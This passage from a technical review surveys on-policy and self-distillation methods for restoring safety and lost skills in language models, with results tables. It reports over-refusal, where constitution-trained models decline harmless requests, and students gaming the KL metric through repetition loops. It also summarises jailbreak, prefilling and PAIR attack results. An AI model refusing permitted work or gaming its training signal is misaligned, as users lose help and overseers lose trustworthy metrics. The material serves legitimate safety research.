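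The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's counterpart with standard pre-training. It continued prompts from the teacher's safety data, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. This distillation had 70% of the weight in the loss, and ordinary fine-tuning on conversations and safety examples had the other 30%, to preserve the student's skills. Shang and colleagues also trained three other students: one on text that the teacher wrote, one with ordinary safety training alone, and one that learned on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned every model on harmless school maths problems and measured the attack success rate before and after.

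| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM after ordinary post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, text written by SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, own text scored by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Student, own text scored by ordinary teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

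Before the maths training, the two students that learned from SafeLM looked equally safe. Afterwards, the one trained on SafeLM's text answered three times as many harmful requests as the one trained on its own text. The student trained on its own text also kept its general ability, even though SafeLM could contribute little to it.

One likely reason is that on-policy training trained the student at the points where it goes wrong. The team examined positions where the original student wrote harmful words. On-policy distillation made these words much less likely, almost as unlikely as they were in SafeLM after post-training, while training on the teacher's text did so far less. However, on-policy distillation used reverse KL, and training on the teacher's text used forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues found that the direction of KL can matter more than who wrote the text, so the comparison does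 not show how much of the gain came from training on the student's own text.

The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. These students split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the team had to match groups of tokens that covered the same words. After the maths training, attack success was 11.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. When the team paired tokens by position instead, attack success for the 3B student was 23.6%, which was worse than with ordinary safety training.

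SmolLM2's advantage also disappeared when enough of the later training data was harmful. In a separate test that replaced some of the maths problems with harmful answers, attack success at 10% harmful data was 51.0% for the distilled student and 57.4% for the one with ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, there was little difference between them. SafeLM's attack success was much lower, at 23.2% with 20% harmful data, so the student had acquired only part of its resistance.

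The same method worked with a teacher pre-trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The student's score on a test of that knowledge rose only from 31.3% to 32.0% after maths training. With a standard unlearning method, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3%.

### Mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes

On-policy scoring compares how likely each token is under the teacher and the student, given the text before it. It does not check whether the answer is right. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the question is how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as simple arithmetic and gave a wrong number instead of zero. The teacher, which answered correctly on its own, heavily penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it followed from what the student had already written.

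This is often a sensible way to assign blame, since the earlier words caused the error. It works less well if the student keeps making the early mistake, because all the later text then trains the student to continue from that mistake as the teacher would. The teacher might return to the right answer or continue with the mistake, so the recovery assumption of Ross and colleagues matters in practice.

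Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested recovery directly. They took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens to maths problems, cut them off at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuations were right 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was only 2 points. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since less of the response is left to change, but the teacher's guidance late in a long response is still of little use.

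Training mainly on prompts that the student gets wrong may therefore backfire. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a larger Qwen3 teacher to train Qwen3-1.7B on 904 maths problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time. They tried eight setups, varying the direction of KL, the size of the teacher and the part of the model trained. Accuracy fell in all eight, even while KL on the training text kept falling. The same software improved a weaker student on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

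The size of the harm is uncertain because the main test, the 2024 AIME, had only 30 problems. Three runs of one setup changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The successful comparison used different models as well as easier problems. The result is still a warning for anyone correcting a fault, because the prompts on which the student fails are the most useful for training on written answers, but with on-policy scoring they can fill the training data with prefixes from which the teacher cannot recover. SafeLM lowered the probability of harmful words in the middle of the student's own text, so recovery probably depends on the fault as well as on the teacher.

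Two other studies measured how often the teacher's rewards have the wrong sign. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) examined the final answers in 1,000 maths responses, half of them right. The reward for the answer had the wrong sign 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. With a 235-billion-parameter teacher, it had the wrong sign 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, because that teacher penalised almost every answer, right or wrong. The ice cube example suggests that these rewards should be least informative at the final answer.

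In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the rewards over each whole response. The sign of the average conflicted with the correctness of the answer in 48.6% of responses from one pair of models and 68.2% from another. Nearly all of these conflicts were right answers with negative scores, since more than 90% of all responses had a negative average. These figures overstate the problem, because the expected reward is negative whenever the two models differ, and the student can still learn as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that a right answer outscored a wrong one about three times in four, even with a teacher that failed to improve the student.

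When Gan and colleagues removed the conflicting responses, average maths scores rose by about 5 points, so filtering is worthwhile where answers can be checked. But training only on the conflicting responses worked almost as well as training on all responses. One student scored 26.3% before training, 43.4% after training on only the conflicting responses, and 44.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation.

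### Replies that the student never writes

A reward cannot reinforce a reply that the student never gives. This is the weakness of reverse KL described earlier. If the student in the three-reply example gave the acceptable reply with a probability of 0.001, the reward for it would be large, about 6.8, but the student would receive it only once in a thousand attempts on average.

When the two models differ a lot, the student often gives very low probability to tokens the teacher favours. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a small student's median probability for such tokens was about 0.0002. With four responses per prompt, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing. When training instead raised the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens directly, without waiting for the student to sample them, average accuracy on maths tests rose from 6.9%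 to 18.3%.

Forward KL is another remedy, and developers can compute it on text that the student wrote. Strauss and colleagues tested it on programming tasks that required software interfaces published after the student's release. The student learned the interfaces with forward KL or a mixture of both directions, but struggled with reverse KL alone. Reverse KL did as well or better on tasks where the student was already fairly competent. Forward KL needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student did not write, and some services do not provide those probabilities.

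Developers can also train the student on written answers first to introduce the new behaviour, then use on-policy distillation to make it reliable. A model that has almost stopped refusing dangerous requests probably needs to see written refusals first. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* takes a similar view of the method on reasoning tasks, where it steers a student towards correct reasoning without raising the limit of what the student can do.

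### Repetition and very long responses

Thinking Machines Lab described reverse KL as "unhackable" because a low value means that the student is doing what the teacher considers likely, but Yu and colleagues found that a student can reach a low value while producing useless text. During training, their student began to repeat itself, in one case writing "You are a helpful assistant" over and over. Any language model that reads enough repetitions will predict another, so the teacher's most likely next token matched the student's 100% of the time, and the median KL between them fell to 0.0004 nats.

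The share of responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. When given the start of a loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases. Averaging the KL over tokens can also hide a loop. If entering the loop adds 10 nats to the KL and the next 10,000 tokens add almost nothing, the average is only about 0.001 nats per token. A falling KL therefore does not show that the text makes sense, so developers have to read or test the responses.

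Loops can also come to dominate training. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for three pairs of models. Training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all responses grew to the length limit, between 30% and 60% of them ended in heavy repetition, and accuracy collapsed. Repeated tokens had earned larger rewards than ordinary ones from the beginning, but they were too rare to matter. Once they became common, each update made them more common. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens and earned 4 to 9 times the average reward of the others.

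Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding complete, well-written solutions to each batch and penalising the student for moving too far from a reference model. Average accuracy was 7.2% higher than with the standard method. Limiting response length also helps. In tests by Li and colleagues, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable in its later stages. In the longest setting, the instability began at the ends of responses and spread backwards, which is consistent with the teacher's guidance being worst there. Refusals and short factual answers fit well within these limits, but faults that appear only in long, multi-step tasks are harder to correct with this method.

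### Which teachers help

A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues found that, for the training to succeed, the teacher should reason similarly to the student and have learned something the student has not.

To test the first condition, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two teachers of similar ability. One was a larger base model from the same family that had learned to reason through RL, and the other was Alibaba's own finished model. The first teacher shared more of its likely next tokens with the student and produced a more accurate student. The two teachers' overlap with their students became similar later in training, but the gap in accuracy remained.

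The test of the second condition used a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, trained on the same data. The teacher scored much higher, but the student did not improve. When the teacher was instead a model of the student's own size that had received further RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

Li and colleagues distilled the small model that had improved through RL towards its own earlier version, and it lost all its gains. They then used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Although this teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same level as it had with the first teacher. On-policy distillation had copied how each teacher reasoned, regardless of its score. A developer who chooses a teacher because it lacks one fault can therefore expect the student to lose any skill for which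 the teacher reasons differently, unless other training protects that skill. SmolLM2 had such protection because its training included ordinary conversations.

If teacher and student reason too differently, fine-tuning the student first can bring them closer. Li and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 responses written by the teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation. This student improved more than one trained only with on-policy distillation, and it stayed ahead. Using the kinds of prompts the teacher was trained on also helped, but it made the student's responses less varied.

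### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Some of the improvement on maths may not come from the teacher. Ding and Zhang restricted training to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, and the student improved about as much as it did when trained on every token. They then removed the teacher and gave all of these tokens the same reward of −0.5, and accuracy again rose steadily. A fixed positive reward of 0.2 made the student produce random text.

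A refined version that applied larger penalties where the student was less certain did better than the teacher. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.4% to 48.9%, while on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter model reached 32.1%. Ding and Zhang argue that unlikely tokens often lead to faulty reasoning, and that penalising them shifts probability to better options the student already has.

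Part of this large gain comes from a low baseline, because the researchers trained and tested the student with its extended reasoning mode switched off. With that mode on, the student already scored 46.6% before training. The training made responses longer and added more words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that it mostly brought back a way of reasoning the model had already learned. The gain is therefore weak evidence about teachers that have something new to offer.

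It is even less relevant to faults such as harmful compliance, where the student often considers the unwanted reply the most likely. In the three-reply example, a penalty on unlikely replies would fall on the acceptable one, at 0.25, and push probability towards the unwanted one, at 0.70. Only the teacher's scores distinguish the two. Shang and colleagues' results support this. They trained two copies of the same student on its own text, each with a different teacher. After the maths training, the attack success rate was 5.2% for the copy taught by SafeLM and 15.8% for the copy taught by the ordinary teacher.

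## Using the same model with better instructions as the teacher

A developer who finds a fault in a model often has no safer model to use as a teacher. But most models behave better when a prompt tells them how, so a copy of the faulty model can act as the teacher if it is given extra instructions, such as a rule, a constitution or a safety guideline. The student is given only the user's request, and training moves its output probabilities towards the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as though it had been given the instructions too.

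### From the prompt to the weights

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this context distillation. Their prompt showed an assistant behaving well, and they trained a model to behave the same way without the prompt. With c for the extra text and π₀ for the original model, the student's target for the next token is

π₀(· | c, x, y₍<ₜ₎),

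while the student itself computes π_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎), without c. The two models start with identical weights, so at first any difference between them comes from c.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) used written answers instead of probabilities. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, then criticised each answer according to a written principle and revised it. Fine-tuning then taught it to give the revised answer straight away. A later stage used RL, with the model's own comparisons of answers replacing human judgements about harm. The advice data that improved Claude Sonnet 4 came from a similar process.

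By 2026, researchers had combined context distillation with on-policy training. The student writes text, and the instructed copy scores it. In an early use, on mathematics, the copy sees a worked solution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of this work, Robert and Qader (2026) describe the teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

At the start of such training, the reward for a token is

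log [ π₀(yₜ | c, x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ].

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, is positive for every token the extra text makes more likely, including tokens unrelated to the fault. An instruction to refuse briefly therefore rewards brevity as well as refusal.

### Choosing an instruction by its effect

Safety has no equivalent of a worked solution, so developers have to find an instruction that makes the model behave safely. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose theirs by experiment in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their method, OPSA, aims to reduce the "safety tax", which is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training.

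The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions that varied in strength, length, style, the reasons they gave and whether they closed loopholes such as fictional framing. They then measured each instruction's teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the original model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. Measuring this rate requires no training, so developers can discard weak instructions before retraining the model.

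To check that the flip rate predicts success, Fu and colleagues trained three models with each of three instructions, using only 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. These are the average results for Qwen3-0.6B:

| Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful requests answered after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Firm | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
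| Strictest | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |

Before training, the model answered 83.2% of the harmful requests. Instructions with higher flip rates also produced safer students in the other two models. Fu and colleagues say that needless refusals did not rise correspondingly, but in all three models these refusals were much more common with the two stronger instructions than with the mild one. The refusal rates also varied widely with the amount of harmless training data, so a high flip rate is a good sign of safety but gives little information about helpfulness.

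The strictest instruction worked best. It forbids partial answers, safer alternatives and academic discussion, and ends "Respond with a brief, clear refusal only." For harmless prompts, the teacher gets a different instruction, to answer fully and add no safety warnings. Developers therefore need to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless, but do not need to write any answers.

The student writes a response y to each prompt x without either instruction. The teacher reads that response after the instruction c(x) that fits the label, and training minimises

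L(θ) = Σₓ E[ Σₜ KL( π₀(· | c(x), x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ) ],

where the expectation is over the student's own responses. This is forward KL, although the main experiments used an equal mixture of forward and reverse. On Qwen3-0.6B, forward KL alone left fewer harmful answers than the mixture, 11.8% against 15.4%, but more needless refusals, 10.3% against 6.4%.

The student isn't given the label, so it has to infer from the request which instruction the teacher received. Suppose it can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests within some group, and 60% of the group is harmful. If the teacher refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, the student minimises forward KL by refusing 60% of each. The student is therefore likely to refuse some harmless requests wherever it is poor at recognising harm.

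### Safety and reasoning after training

The main experiments used 40,000 prompts and five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two kinds of fine-tuning on written answers. In SafeChain, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. In ThinkSafe, the student wrote its own, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a filter removed unsafe ones. The averages across the five models were:

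| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA almost eliminated the average loss in reasoning performance in mathematics, science and programming. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe left slightly fewer harmful answers than OPSA (1.1% against 1.9%). On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA left fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe (3.9% against 13.8%) but produced more needless refusals (11.9% against 4.6%).

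ThinkSafe is a useful comparison because its answers also came from the model itself. The gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe suggests that training on the student's own rollouts helps, but does not prove it, because OPSA, unlike ThinkSafe, also used the teacher's full probabilities and instructed the teacher to be helpful on harmless prompts.

The instructed and uninstructed models differed most in the first 10 tokens of their responses, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about 30 tokens. Accordingly, OPSA's clearest advantage was against prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer and makes the model continue it. These attacks succeeded 37.3% of the time on the original Qwen3-1.7B, 3.8% after ThinkSafe and never after OPSA.

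Protection against other attacks was less consistent. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly revises the request in response to the target's answers, succeeded 12.8% of the time against Qwen3-8B after OPSA and 8.6% after ThinkSafe. Jailbreak prompts written by people worked on the OPSA-trained Qwen3-8B in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one prompt succeeded for 61.6% of the harmful tasks.

### Training from a written policy

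Developers may have a written policy for a new risk well before they have examples of good answers. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Alibaba, that needs only the policy. A strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. A copy of the student with the policy in its prompt then acts as the teacher.

Many of the invented requests are of little use because the student already handles them safely, or because they are badly written. Wu and colleagues score each request by generating one response with the policy and one without it. The score is

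s(x) = ℓ(response without policy) − ℓ(response with policy),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student, without the policy, gives to the response. If these averages are −0.3 and −1.5, the score is 1.2, and the policy has changed the behaviour a great deal. Training uses the requests with the highest scores. Compared with choosing requests at random, this raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 74.1% to 87.6% on one test and from 72.0% to 84.2% on another.

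The team also compared the finished model with one that simply had the policy in its prompt, and with SFT on safe answers based on the policy:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered in full | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

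PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than SFT, but it did less damage to the model's other abilities. It also worked with specialised policies. The average harmfulness of the model's answers fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a five-point scale for unsafe legal requests, and from 4.3 to 2.2 for unsafe financial requests. The model's score on a separate test of financial questions stayed at 42.0%, whereas SFT lowered it to 35.3%. All these tests used single text prompts, so they don't show whether the policy still holds in a long conversation.

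### Style that comes along with safety

An instruction usually changes more than the behaviour it describes. In mathematics, a teacher that has seen the solution rarely uses words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to avoid them too, even though it has to work out the answer without the solution. Robert and Qader report that this kind of training lowered the accuracy of some reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. It can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

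Robert and Qader argue that extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see when deployed. A general safety rule should meet this standard better than a worked solution, because the same rule applies to every request. But Wen, Liu and colleagues found in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) that a safety constitution caused a similar problem in models that read both text and images.

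In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B learned from a copy of itself that had a constitution in its prompt. Judges then compared the retrained model's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50% means no change. The safety score rose to 64.5%, but the helpfulness score fell to 25.0%. Answers also became shorter and more alike. When asked how trainers prepare elephants for the circus, the original model explained the methods and condemned the cruel ones, while the retrained model began by declining to help.

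The student's answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it was not copying the wording. Wen and colleagues found that the constitution made the teacher itself terse and cautious. They argue that reverse KL made this worse by penalising the student for any answer the teacher was unlikely to give. Adding forward KL where the teacher's predictions were uncertain kept most of the helpfulness (45.9%), but the safety score was only 50.8%.

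Their explanation treats safety and expressiveness as two linked directions in the space of possible answers. If the correlation ρ between them is negative, a push away from unsafe content also reduces expressiveness, by |ρ| times as much. With a correlation of −0.5, each unit of movement away from unsafe content would reduce expressiveness by half a unit. This picture is idealised, and the measured changes in the teacher's answers are stronger evidence.

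COPSD addresses this problem by fine-tuning the teacher before it trains the student. One part of the training data pairs the constitution with ordinary prompts and the model's original answers, so that the teacher learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is present. For safety prompts, stronger models write answers that follow the constitution. The original model then rewrites these in its own words, and the team selects a sample of the rewrites whose lengths match those of the original model's normal answers.

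With this teacher, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness against the original. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, fell only from 74.8% to 72.7%. Leaving out the model's original answers reduced that score to 64.6%. However, some of the safety gain disappeared, as 81.1% of the model's answers on another test were safe, compared with 91.7% for the terse model. COPSD is also not pure self-teaching, because other models supplied some of the teacher's answers.

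Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, kept the same teacher but changed which tokens the student learns from. They found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL between student and teacher, but 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were punctuation, common words or positions where both models preferred the same token with different confidence.

EOPSA compares the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens and trains the student only where the difference concerns safety. For example, if the student's most likely token is "The" and the teacher's is "But" or "Wait", the teacher may be turning from compliance to refusal. Other useful changes replace a word like "make" with "check", which introduces checking, or add words such as "illegal". Before training, a judge model compiles a list of these changes for each family of student models. In tests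 on Qwen3-1.7B, training used about 7 tokens per response, compared with about 800 under OPSA.

### Guidance after an unsafe opening

In on-policy training, the teacher often has to continue from a bad start. In the maths experiments by Li and colleagues, the teacher's help became less useful as the student's text grew longer. Liu and colleagues found the same with safety when they let the student begin answering a harmful request and had the instructed teacher finish the answer. They found that the teacher brought the response back to safety less often when the student's opening was longer, and they call the share of successful recoveries the teacher rescue rate.

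EOPSA uses this rate to limit the length of the student's responses during training. The limit is the longest of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of responses. Training began at 128 tokens, and by step 50 the student's openings had become safe enough for the limit to rise to 1,024.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the combined method did better than OPSA on all three main measures:

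| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the tokens. Removing that step lowered the safety score to 86.1%, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it only to 89.2%. The advantage over OPSA was less consistent on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where safety improved from 93.4% to 96.1% but needless refusals rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

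Training on very short responses can achieve most of the correction. When Liu and colleagues trained on every token but fixed the response limit at 32 tokens, the model handled 80.3% of harmful requests safely, an improvement about four-fifths as large as with the adaptive limit. This fits OPSA's finding that whether a model complies or refuses is usually decided in the first few words, and it suggests that long rollouts add little when the aim is a refusal.

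### Removing cues from the teacher's prompt

In consistency training, the teacher gets a shorter prompt than the student. If a model answers a question correctly but changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, its original answer can be the training target both with and without the suggestion, so no one has to write an instruction or a correct answer.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced a simple version, BCT. The model answers a clean prompt, then developers add a misleading cue to the prompt and fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the altered version. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% with kinds of cue not used in training.

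In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On multiple-choice questions where the user favoured a wrong option, Gemma 3 27B avoided that option 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Gemini improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2%. Using the current model as its own teacher avoids passing on an older model's weaknesses. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its avoidance rate to 81.4%. It also cut Gemini's score on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas BCT left it at 89.1%.

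The team also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its words. Their method, ACT, minimises

average over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped prompt, t, l) − h₀(clean prompt, t, l)‖²,

where h is the activity at token t and layer l, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. It compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. ACT was about as good as BCT against sycophancy.

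Against jailbreaks the two methods behaved very differently. Here the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, and the wrapped prompt adds something like a role-play or hides the request in a list of harmless ones. The training set contained only cases where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
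|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| SFT on an older Gemini's answers | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly stopped the jailbreaks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests, probably because every training example was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with full answers would fix this, but they did not test it. Training on the older Gemini's answers caused less over-refusal than BCT did, so fresh answers are not always better.

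A clean prompt can be a good teacher only if the model behaves well on it. If a model gives dangerous help when asked plainly, consistency training would make it give the same help when the request is disguised. Developers also need to know which cues to add, and the method could teach a model to ignore details that matter.

### Faults that instructions do not reach

The teacher's instructions can add new information, such as the text of a regulation, but the model must already be able to act on it. If the model still misbehaves when given the instructions, the teacher gives high probability to the same misbehaviour, and the student has no better behaviour to learn from it. For this reason, Fu and colleagues expect OPSA to help less where earlier training has overwritten a model's knowledge of what is safe.

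The results are consistent with this. Before training, R1-Distill-1.5B gave harmful answers to about 88% of the harmful requests in one test. The strictest instruction made its answers safe for about 54% of the requests, which leaves roughly a third unsafe. After training on the small datasets with that instruction, the model still answered 34.7% harmfully. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same subtraction leaves about 6%, and the trained model answered 5.1% harmfully. These estimates are approximate because the two rates subtracted come from separate measurements. Training R1-Distill-1.5B on the full dataset lowered its rate to 25.0%, which is below the estimate.

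A student can also end up better than its teacher was at the start. PolicyAlign's student answered 7.0% of harmful requests without seeing the policy, while the original model answered 19.3% with the policy in its prompt. One probable reason is that the teacher improves along with the student during training, because its weights are a moving average of the student's.

Suppose an instruction always multiplies the odds of refusing by ten. A model that refuses 10% of the time would refuse 53% of the time with the instruction. Once the student has learned to refuse 53% of the time without the instruction, a teacher with the student's new weights would refuse 92% of the time, and the student could improve again. A teacher frozen at the original weights would still refuse 53% of the time.

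An updated teacher can also amplify faults. If the instruction makes answers shorter as well as safer, repeated updates could shorten them further. Robert and Qader warn that a teacher updated too quickly absorbs the student's errors instead of correcting them, while one that never changes limits how far the student can improve. If the instruction has no effect on the fault, each update multiplies the odds by one and leaves the fault as common as before.

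## Using an earlier version of the model as the teacher

Many faults appear during fine-tuning, when a model that behaved well learns a new task and loses its safety or some other ability. Developers usually still have a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning, called a checkpoint. It can act as the teacher because it shows the lost behaviour without special instructions. But it lacks whatever the fine-tuning taught, so it is hard for the student to copy the old behaviour without losing the new skill.

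### Restoring a lost skill

In its experiment with company documents, described earlier, Thinking Machines Lab tested Qwen3-8B on both knowledge of the company and following instructions at each stage of training:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
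| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data already let the model learn from its earlier version, because the company had the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public dataset. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no share preserved all of it. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less about the company.

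In the last step, the student answered the same kind of chat prompts, and the original model scored each token. The original model had not been trained on the documents, but this did little harm because none of the prompts concerned them. The score on company questions even rose by five points.

Most of the protection came from the chat data, which raised the figure from 45% to 79%. Distillation then recovered four of the six points still missing. It started from the model trained on mixed data, so the result does not show whether distillation could have repaired the much larger loss without the chat data.

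Instruction-following declined even when the training data was entirely chat. The company found the same effect when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, which should have taught it nothing new. SFT's changes to token scores cancel out over all the answers the model could give, but not over a single batch, so the weights drift. The training answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors build up.

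On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher avoids this problem because the rewards are zero while the student and teacher agree, and they push the student back if it drifts.

### When only part of the skill returns

Recovery was much weaker in a study of a medical model built from Qwen3-8B. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general prompts and the medical model as the teacher on medical ones. They did the same for a role-play model built from a smaller Qwen3. The original models' training prompts were not public, so they used 10,000 prompts from another dataset.

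| Test | Original | Specialised | Ordinary distillation | CaMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model, following instructions | 84.7% | 49.0% | 48.1% | 59.9% |
| Medical model, average of nine general tests | 53.4 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 45.8 |
| Role-play model, following instructions | 83.2% | 67.7% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Role-play model, average of nine general tests | 53.4 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 49.1 |

The recovery was weak partly because the two teachers moved the weights in conflicting directions. The team compared the gradients, the directions in which each teacher's scores would change the weights, and found that moving towards one teacher usually meant moving away from the other. Averaging the gradients cancelled part of the correction.

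CaMOPD, the team's method, alternates three training steps with the original model as teacher and one with the specialised model as teacher. It also concentrates on the responses where student and teacher disagree most. The medical model kept its medical skill, scoring 54.7 compared with 54.5 before the repair, but regained only about a third of its lost ability to follow instructions, while the role-play model regained about four-fifths. Both repairs used prompts from the same general dataset, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the whole difference.

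### Old checkpoints in large training pipelines

Developers of large models now use this method routinely because they train in stages, and each stage can weaken what the model learned in the one before. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a teacher taken from an earlier stage "a memory of a previous training stage". *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese open model, describes a final stage of on-policy distillation that uses the last checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher. Each teacher scores the student's responses to prompts from that teacher's own training.

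NVIDIA did something similar in the middle of training, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Some RL stages had shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt mathematics, so NVIDIA used the checkpoint from before any RL as the maths teacher. Two later checkpoints taught other skills. Training usually settled within 40 to 50 steps. With this method, the score on a test of difficult user requests rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RL from human preferences reached 80.7 in 160 steps. NVIDIA also used an old checkpoint to limit unwanted change in a later model. In the second distillation stage described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model from the end of the first stage accounted for 10% of the teaching, alongside four specialists.

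An earlier checkpoint can be useful even if it is worse overall. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) saved 100 checkpoints while training a small model to answer questions with a search tool. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of the difference is probably luck, since in a hundred attempts the model will solve some questions that it can't answer reliably.

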